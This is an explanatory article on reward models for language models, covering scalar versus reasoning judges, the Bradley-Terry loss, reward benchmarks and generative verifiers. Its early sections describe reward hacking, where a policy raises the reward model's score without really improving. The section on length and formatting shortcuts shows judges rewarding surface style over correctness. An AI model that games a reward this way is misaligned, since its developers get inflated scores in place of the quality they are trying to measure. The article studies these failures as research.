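# Generative reward models that reason or critique before scoring

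## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model judges how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgments to pick the best of several responses or to train a model to write better ones. Most reward models are language models modified to take in a prompt and a response and output a number. Others write a critique of the response or a long chain of reasoning before giving a judgment. Models that judge in text, or by the probability of a piece of text, are called generative reward models. Researchers still disagree about how much writing first improves the judgment and whether the improvement justifies the extra computation.

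### What the score is for

The simplest use of these scores is best-of-N. A language model samples N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes both best-of-N and a variant called rejection sampling, in which developers keep the highest-scoring responses as data for further training.

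Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies much more heavily on the score. The language model in training, called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, established the usual procedure. InstructGPT's developers trained a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They reduced the reward by a penalty that grew as the policy moved further from the starting model. A later alternative to PPO, called GRPO, compares each sampled response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

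In both uses, the reward model is an imperfect substitute for a standard such as the opinion of careful people or the correctness of a proof. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets higher scores from the reward model without getting better by that standard. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, but the reward model learned from a finite sample of them. As the policy changes, its responses move further from that sample, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

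Over-optimization can also occur when a reward model is used only to select among responses, without any training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses per problem and measured the quality of the top-scored response as the pool grew from 1 to 32. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that scores well. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models picked worse responses from a large pool than from a smaller one.

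### Learning from preference pairs

Each training example usually contains a prompt, a response that a labeler chose, and a response that the labeler rejected. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Preference labels are noisy, and *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older human preference sets at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed.

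Nobody tells the model what score a response deserves. It has to infer scores from choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins more often, though not always. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

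If a reward model gives two responses scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the implied probability that a labeler prefers the first response is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 imply the same probability. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only differences between scores matter, so a score has no natural zero and a 2.0 alone means very little.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

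loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

If the labeler chose the first response, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeler chose the other one, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is 0.18 in size when the model agreed with the labeler and 0.82 when it did not, so a label that contradicts the model's prediction moves the scores about four and a half times as much. Over many thousands of pairs, these adjustments raise the scores of chosen responses and lower those of rejected ones.

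A verifier judges whether a solution is correct rather than whether it is preferred. Developers can train one without pairs of responses by labeling each solution right or wrong and teaching the model to predict the label.

### Three ways to produce a judgment

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. One response correctly says that the experiment illustrates quantum superposition. A second response is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong because entanglement is a link between particles. A third, longer response repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

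A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Normally, a final layer converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A scalar reward model replaces that layer with a scalar head, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden state at the end of the response and outputs a single number. This takes one pass through the network, and the model writes no text. The scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues ran on the cat example gave 4.48 to the correct response, 4.47 to the one-word error and 4.66 to the longer error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores imply about a 50% chance of preferring the correct response to the one-word error, and a 54% chance of preferring the longer error to the correct response.

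A reward model can also use *the probability of a verdict token* as its score. The language model keeps its ordinary final layer. A question such as "Is this answer correct?" follows the prompt and response, and the score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". If that probability were 0.7 for the superposition response and 0.4 for the entanglement response, the reward model would rank them correctly. This method also takes a single pass, and it is the starting point for verification as next-token prediction. The model now judges a response the same way it answers questions, by predicting the next token, but it still can't write out any reasoning before it gives the score.

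A generative reward model can write a rationale before its verdict. For example, it might write that a cat both alive and dead is in a superposition of states, that entanglement would need two linked particles, and that the response therefore names the wrong concept. Then it writes "No". Because a language model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, the verdict can depend on the rationale, including any mistakes in it. A second sample may reason differently and reach a different verdict, so some methods sample several rationales and average or count the verdicts, which is called voting over rationales.

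The cat example shows why someone might want the rationale. The right and wrong answers differ by one word, and a scalar head has to register that word's importance in a single pass, even if length and polish favor the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues picked the example to illustrate a weakness, so it does not show that scalar models fail in general.

### One response, two, or several

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time. Scalar reward models are used this way too, although they are trained on pairs. A pairwise judge compares two responses and picks one, and a listwise judge compares several at once. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, the judge receives four responses in shuffled order and picks the best.

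Scoring 16 responses takes 16 pointwise scores, but judging every pair takes 120 comparisons. Pointwise scores can be used directly in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, while pairwise verdicts must first be converted into a ranking or a number. But a judge that compares two responses directly can catch a difference too small to show in separate scores out of ten. Malik and colleagues tested generative models both by having them rate single responses and by having them pick the best of four. They reported whichever method worked better for each model, so a published score for a generative judge may reflect the better of two set-ups.

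### Prompting an untrained judge

Before anyone trained generative reward models on a large scale, researchers prompted strong chatbots to judge responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this practice LLM-as-a-judge and tested it systematically for the first time. Its pairwise prompt gave the model a question and two answers, and told it to compare the answers, explain briefly, and then choose A, B or a tie. Prompting a model to explain before its verdict therefore predates training one to do so. With this prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

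In the same study, Zheng and colleagues showed each judge two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24%, mostly because it favored whichever answer came first. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. They also padded answers by inserting a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

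"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers to ten math questions. In 20 judgments, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, including on some problems it solved correctly when asked on its own. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and showing it a reference answer cut them to 3. The sample is very small and the models are long out of date, but the result suggests that a judge can fail to use knowledge it has unless the procedure draws it out.

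### What the benchmarks measure

Claims about reward models rest largely on a handful of public test sets, which differ in where their right answers come from.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model earns a point when it ranks the chosen response higher, so guessing yields 50%. The prompts fall into four sections: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and near-miss answers), Safety, and Reasoning (math and code). The math pairs contrast reference answers with faulty model output, so a reward model might tell them apart by style. Top models also score up to 97% on the Reasoning section, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

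RM-Bench tests for the style problem directly. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct response and the subtly wrong one. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, a leading scalar model of 2024, scored 46.6% on these, which is worse than guessing.

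RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the one right response from four instead of from a pair, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, cover factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety and focus (whether a response stays on the question). A sixth category, Ties, contains questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Models that led on the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2.

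Two further benchmarks take their labels from automatic checks of correctness. PPE Correctness, the half of Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations that does not use human votes, draws on five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, which was not asked to make errors. JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), contains 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-4o to a question that it gets right only some of the time. A judge sees each pair in both orders and fails the pair if its verdicts conflict. This makes low scores hard to interpret, because Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance, but a judge that chose at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. Scalar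 reward models score each response alone, so the order does not affect their verdicts.

RMB, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), is the broadest in subject matter, with 37 kinds of request that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. It includes a best-of-N test in which the reward model must rank the winning response above every losing one. Its labels come from GPT-4's scores, so a high score on RMB reflects agreement with GPT-4 as much as with people. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs that they checked.

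How well these benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness depends on how the model is used. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results. In PPO training, however, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality. Some top scorers improved the policy little, which Malik and colleagues attribute mainly to the reward model and the policy having started from different fine-tuned versions of the same base model. All 17 reward models in those PPO runs were scalar, so the experiment doesn't show how benchmark scores relate to training results for reward models that write before they judge.

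### Where the positions divide

One view is that a reward model should score in a single pass, because a scalar head takes little compute and good preference data can teach it most of what it needs. Another is that it should reason and then judge in words, because some responses cannot be assessed without working through them; a generative model trained to do this at length is a reasoning reward model. A hybrid reward model combines the two approaches by writing a critique and then computing a scalar from the prompt, the response and the critique. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls this design semi-scalar. General assessments of generative models conflict. Lambert's chapter reports that they tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks, while *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they generally do better but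 are more compute-intensive to run and harder to train. Both statements could hold for different tasks and models, so the dispute depends on narrower questions: which tasks gain from reasoning before the verdict, and whether the gain holds on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input absent from the training data. It also matters what a policy learns to exploit when it trains against each kind of judge, whether the rationale is faithful (reflects what actually produced the verdict), and how much extra computation a more accurate verdict justifies.

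## The case for scoring in a single pass

Advocates of scalar reward models attribute the models' weak results to poor training data. If they are right, better preference data could bring the improvement that others expect from reasoning, and each judgment would still take only one pass.

### Better data in place of reasoning

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a large scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They noticed that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Other teams had tried new loss functions on one family of 27-billion-parameter models, but every variant had a lower average score than the original across seven benchmarks, so the bottleneck was probably the data.

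The team at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, then cleaned them in two stages. In the first, language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a user would want, and how to judge it. Human annotators used these descriptions to label a portion of the pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and have code run, and they could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves. The team then trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human labels. For each test pair, they retrieved similar unlabeled pairs, taking more when the reward model had done worse. They retrieved eight if its prediction was wrong, four if it was right and had given the chosen response a probability of 0.6, and one if that probability was 0.9. Language models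 labeled the new pairs with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

The second stage used no human labor. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, screened the remaining pairs. A pair survived if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. The two stages together left 26 million pairs.

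Liu, Zeng and colleagues used them to train eight scalar models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. One of the eight, marked 40M below, also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column averages the five benchmarks shown, RMB, and the human-preference half of PPE.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
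|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 93.3 | – | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 | – |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-1.7B | Scalar | 90.3 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 40M | Scalar | 97.8 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
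| The labeling models, voting together | Generative | 93.9 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 |

INF-ORM was the best open scalar model before this series, but a model in the series about one-fortieth its size had a higher average score. The new 8B judge also produced a better policy in reinforcement learning than the older 27B Skywork judge. Both runs started from the same Llama-3.1-8B model, and the policy trained with the new judge averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for the other.

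These results depended on curation and human labels as well as quantity. In an earlier 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave almost no improvement, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform INF-ORM. After eight rounds, the full first-stage procedure reached an average score of 83, while a version that relied on language models without human guidance stalled at about 74.

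The series does less well when judging requires working out the right answer. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, scored 86.2 to the best Skywork model's 83.4. It led by 100 to 85.7 on coding but trailed by 67.5 to 79.9 on knowledge. The labeling models, voting together, also beat every Skywork model on both correctness benchmarks. Several of them reason before they answer, and some could search the web. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe their method as distilling knowledge from language models into a reward model. Reasoning therefore contributed to the Skywork scores, but it happened once, during labeling, and the scalar model learned from the resulting verdicts. The results are evidence that a reward model need not reason afresh at every judgment, but they don't show whether a scalar model could have become this good without reasoning judges to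 learn from.

### Scores fine enough to learn from

A scalar head can output any number, while a judge that writes its verdict usually outputs a whole number from a short scale. This difference matters in GRPO, which computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of all responses to the same prompt from the response's own reward and, in its original form, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

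Suppose a policy samples eight responses and a judge with a ten-point scale gives each of them a 7. Every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge gives seven 7s and one 8, the top response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training pushes down the second-best response as hard as the worst. A scalar model might score the same eight responses from 1.9 to 2.6 in steps of 0.1, which would give each a different advantage, evenly spaced from −1.53 to 1.53.

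*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a version of this for rewards that combine a judge's score for a reasoning trace with whether an executor succeeds in using it. If the judge gives every trace in a group the same score, the combined reward ranks them exactly as execution success alone would. Ties are common, at least on subjective material. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared 21 pointwise judges of research ideas and found that judges limited to whole numbers often gave the same score in more than 40 to 60% of comparisons. General reward models with continuous scores tied far less often. These rates overstate how often GRPO would get no signal, however, because a tied pair is much more likely than a tie among all eight responses.

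Generative judges can avoid most ties without a scalar head. Before a judge writes a score, it has a probability for every number on the scale. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives an expected score. Suppose the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one response, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The judge would write "7" for both, but their expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that taking the most probable score can erase a difference that the expected score keeps.

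Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the remedy on four language models. The expected score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models wrote scores from 1 to 9 for RewardBench pairs, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected score favored the right response about 70% of the time. Widening the scale to 99 points helped much less than taking the expected score, as GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 24%.

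The same experiments found that this remedy conflicts with reasoning. Once a judge has written an explanation that points to a 7, it puts nearly all its probability on 7, so the expected score barely differs from the written one. Explaining first cut the spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities by more than half. It also lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's expected scores on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%, though GPT-4o lost only 0.6 points. None of the four judges had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, so the effect may differ in size for reasoning reward models.

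Later methods train the judge to produce a continuous score. *REAL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make the expected score accurate. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) has the judge write a critique and then computes an expected score from the probabilities of the digits, so that proof steps worth 3.6 and 4.4 do not both become a 4. *RLBFF* (2025) lets its generative model reason and then uses the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the reward. Scalar models are therefore no longer the only ones that can give a continuous score, but they still do so with less compute.

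Finer scores help only if the differences between them reflect differences in quality. In the GRPO example, scores spaced 0.001 apart would produce the same advantages as scores spaced 0.1 apart, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the eight responses were equally good, the policy would be learning from noise. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 tests how reward models score equally good answers. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, part of the Ties score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The smallest Skywork-V2 model scored 34.0 on Ties and the best scored 83.9, while LMUnit, a generative model that checks responses against written criteria, scored 90.6.

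### Close fit to the training data

The Bradley-Terry loss acts directly on the score, so every labeled pair determines the direction and size of the change to a scalar model's scores. A generative model trained by reinforcement learning gets a coarser signal, since a single reward covers an entire rationale and its verdict. This may be why scalar models fit familiar data so well. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation with the correct order of 0.673 for a scalar model and 0.588 for a generative one on held-out examples from the training sources.

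Scalar models also do well on RewardBench 2. In a 2025 comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, the 8B Skywork-V2 model scored 84.1, ahead of general-purpose chatbots such as Gemini 2.5 Flash (77.2) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). The highest-scoring generative model, a 72B version of LMUnit, reached 82.1. The 40M Skywork model scored 86.5 and led every category except Ties. Its largest lead was in precise instruction following, where it scored 67.8 and no model outside the Skywork-V2 series scored above 55.3.

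The models in these rankings differ in base model, size and training data as well as in whether they reason, and few developers have 26 million curated pairs. A small scalar model can outscore a much larger generative one, but the rankings don't isolate what reasoning would add if both kinds were trained on the same data.

### Distilling a judge that writes

A developer with a good generative judge can use it to train a scalar model and then run only the scalar model. The usual method trains the scalar model only on the judge's choice between two responses. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer more than this choice. Their judge, either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, writes down what is wrong with a rejected response, then corrects the response with as few changes as possible. In one example, a response recommends `L[0]` for getting the last element of a Python list,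 and the judge changes only the index, to `L[-1]`. The two versions match in length and style, so the scalar model has to learn from the error itself.

The teacher also scores both versions, with its diagnosis still in view, and the student learns the size of the difference:

loss = ((student's score for chosen − student's score for rejected) − (teacher's score for chosen − teacher's score for rejected))².

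If the teacher's scores are 8 and 5 and the student's differ by 1, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The Bradley-Terry loss would treat a small improvement and a serious correction the same way. Another term trains the student to keep predicting the teacher's text, to preserve its general language ability.

The students had 3 billion parameters and learned from a 10,000-example subset of an existing preference dataset. With GPT-4o as the teacher, a student that learned only from GPT-4o's choices scored 70.3 on RewardBench, and a student trained with the full method scored 79.5. GPT-4o scored 82.4, so the full method closed about three-quarters of the gap. It closed less of the gap on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The same two students scored 13.6 and 32.2 on these, and GPT-4o scored 48.2.

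### Length and formatting as shortcuts

The figure of 13.6 illustrates the main objection to scalar models. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which response won. If winning responses in the training data tend to be longer or have more headings and lists, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length and formatting, and nothing in the procedure makes it check the content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a model that cannot reason tends to pick up these surface correlations and miss qualities that take deep reasoning to assess.

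RM-Bench makes the habit visible. Its easy comparisons give the correct response the more elaborate style, and its normal ones match the styles. A model that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100 on the easy comparisons and 0 on the hard ones. The student with 13.6 on the hard comparisons scored 91.9 on the easy ones, which is close to that pattern. Larger scalar models show it in a milder form in the results that Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected:

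| Scalar model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

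Two of the three largest models do worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, so a larger model doesn't reliably fix the problem. Having a model write out its judgment doesn't either, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 48.2 and 45.9 as prompted judges in the tests by Zhou, Huang and colleagues. Training data makes a large difference. When their 3B student learned from the dataset's existing preference labels instead of GPT-4o's choices, with the same plain loss, its score on the hard comparisons rose from 13.6 to 43.2.

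The last rows of the table are the best evidence against the objection, because the 40M model loses only about four points between easy and hard. But the 8B Qwen3 and Llama models above it were trained on the same 26 million pairs, and their hard scores differ by 16 points. Good data can evidently remove most of the bias in one base model and leave much of it in another of the same size. Language models also wrote most of the responses in both RM-Bench and the Skywork training data, so a high RM-Bench score is weaker evidence about kinds of text that the training pairs did not cover.

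## Verification as next-token prediction

Mathematics is a convenient domain for testing whether a judge scores more accurately when it writes out its reasoning first. A program can label a solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, and a single wrong word or digit can invalidate a long, confidently written solution. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to verify solutions by predicting the next token, first with only a "Yes" or "No" and then with a rationale before the verdict. Mahan and colleagues applied a similar idea to preferences the same year in *Generative Reward Models*. The language models that Zhang and colleagues used are long out of date, but later verifiers still use most of their method.

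### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their direct verifier to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, in equal numbers, with the ordinary loss for next-token prediction. The score is the probability of the verdict token:

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question).

This score is closer to a scalar head than it looks. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state, and then converts the logits into probabilities. When "Yes" and "No" take up nearly all of the probability,

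P("Yes") ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(logit of "Yes" − logit of "No"))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of scores. Each logit is a weighted sum, and the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum. The direct verifier therefore amounts to a scalar head whose starting weights come from what the model has already learned about the words "Yes" and "No".

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) still uses the direct score, in a verifier for translations of ordinary language into formal logic. The verifier divides the probability of the positive answer tokens by the combined probability of the positive and negative ones. It keeps the ordinary output layer because, according to the paper, a new, randomly initialized head can disrupt what the model learned in pretraining and make training unstable.

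### Learning to solve and to verify together

A verifier that keeps its ordinary output layer can also go on learning to write solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on both tasks at once:

loss = loss on verification examples + λ × loss on correct solutions.

In the second term, the model sees only the problem and learns to write a correct solution. The weight λ was 1/3 for string-manipulation tasks and 1/4 for grade-school math. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) had used a similar idea. Its verifiers were trained on equal parts verification examples and ordinary language data, and their score came from the logit of a special token.

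Adding solutions to the training mix improved verification on every task Zhang and colleagues tried, although adding too many solutions made it worse. Learning to verify with rationales also made the model better at solving problems.

The second effect has held up better than the first. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models either only to solve math problems or only to judge their own solutions. Each model then judged solutions written by another model. Training to solve barely changed the accuracy of the 1.5B model's verdicts (from 45.6% to 46.0%), lowered the 3B model's from 59.8% to 55.2%, and raised the 7B model's from 64.5% to 68.8%. Models trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. The 7B versions averaged 38.4% and 38.9% on six benchmarks,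 and the one trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Zhang and colleagues added solutions to verification training, while Chen and colleagues trained each model on only one task.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, combined solving and verifying more tightly. Their 1.5B model writes a critique and a score of 0 or 1 after each step of its own solution. It accepted 89.8% of its correct final answers but rejected only 42.6% of its wrong ones. Its average accuracy was 48.4% with the critiques and 48.5% without them, so writing them did not help the model correct itself as it went.

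### A rationale before the verdict

The second verifier in *Generative Verifiers* is GenRM-CoT, named for chain of thought, the practice of having a model reason in text before it answers. After the instruction "Let's verify step by step", it writes a rationale. The question about correctness follows, and the score is again the probability of "Yes":

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, rationale, question).

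To vote over rationales, Zhang and colleagues averaged this probability over K samples, with K = 32 unless they noted otherwise:

score = (P₁("Yes") + P₂("Yes") + … + P₃₂("Yes")) / 32.

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.

In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off the two when bought together. The solution mistakenly applies the discount to a single $10 charge, gets $8 for the bundle, and concludes that Tim saves $42. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999. GenRM-CoT calculated that the bundle costs $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 in total and saves $34, and it answered "No". Its average "Yes" probability over 32 rationales was 0.0015, so none of the rationales led to a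 probability of even 5%.

The rationales agreed much less on a harder problem, about the equation of a line. The solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, but the constant should be −13. The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.827, and GenRM-CoT scored it 0.438. If every rationale led to a probability close to 0 or 1, about 14 of the 32 accepted the wrong solution, and a verifier that sampled only one would have had a 44% chance of accepting it.

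### Where the training rationales came from

GenRM-CoT has to learn from examples of good rationales. For the string tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that produced them without errors. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they used Gemini 1.0 Pro, the same Google model that had written the solutions. Simply prompting the model to check each solution and keeping the rationales whose verdict matched the known label would have let many poor ones through, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time.

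To get better rationales, the researchers showed Gemini a reference solution that had reached the right answer. They labeled it "Expected Answer" in the prompt and told Gemini to use it to find any wrong step in the solution being checked. They then filtered the rationales by verdict and kept a solution only if more than half of its rationales agreed with the automatic answer checker, because the checker sometimes rejects correct answers and faulty reasoning sometimes reaches correct ones. The researchers did not give the verifier the reference solutions, so its inputs in training matched its inputs in use.

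The rationales that GenRM-CoT writes still contain the phrase "Expected Answer", followed by the verifier's own attempt at the step. In the cable example, it arrives at $16 this way. Learning to imitate rationales written with access to the answer seems to have taught it to redo each step and compare the results.

On GSM8K, rationales written with a reference produced a significantly better verifier than those written without one. Training on several rationales per solution also worked better than training on one, perhaps because it kept the verifier from learning the errors in any single rationale.

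### Best-of-N results

Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on three kinds of problem.

- **Algorithmic tasks.** One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and the other was to sort words alphabetically. The verifiers learned from lists of two to four words and faced lists of five or six. Gemma-2B, a small open model, served both as the solver and as the base for the verifiers. Accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to that of an oracle that picks a correct solution whenever there is one.
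- **GSM8K.** A Gemma2-9B verifier learned from up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions to each of about 7,200 problems. It then chose among 16 solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro to each test problem, and accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4%.
- **MATH.** The verifier trained on grade-school problems chose among 32 solutions to each of 500 high-school competition problems. Accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%.

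The lower figure in each pair is for a single solution with no verifier, so the increase includes what any competent verifier would add. Results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, can be used to separate that gain from the gain specific to GenRM-CoT. On abstract algebra, the scalar verifier raised accuracy from 37.9% to 50% and GenRM-CoT raised it to 53.5%, so the scalar verifier achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement. On elementary mathematics, the two were half a point apart, at 90.6% and 91.1%.

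On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. But generating 32 rationales for each solution requires about 160 rationales in total, while the scalar verifier needs 32 passes without generating text. The result shows better selection from a small pool, but comparing efficiency would require giving both verifiers the same computing budget.

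The verifiers needed training as well as reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge with the same number of rationales, it did worse than their much smaller fine-tuned Gemma models.

### Judging each step

A correct verdict can come with a faulty rationale. In another example from *Generative Verifiers*, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution correctly adds these up to 7.5 hours, but then calculates the share spent on editing by dividing 90 by 7.5 instead of 1.5 by 7.5, and gets 12% instead of 20%. GenRM-CoT identified the wrong division and rejected the solution, but it also marked the correct sum as an error. A filter that checks only the final verdict would keep this rationale as a training example.

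Many later verifiers judge every step of a solution. Researchers call them process reward models, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the generative kind as working in two stages, "think" and "judge". In *R-PRM* (2025), for example, the model analyzes the earlier steps, the purpose and data of the current one, and its calculations, and then answers "yes" or "no". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, extended the "Yes" probability to single steps:

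score of step t = P("Yes" | problem, steps 1 to t, rationales for steps 1 to t).

GenPRM also writes code to check a step and reads the output before it gives a verdict.

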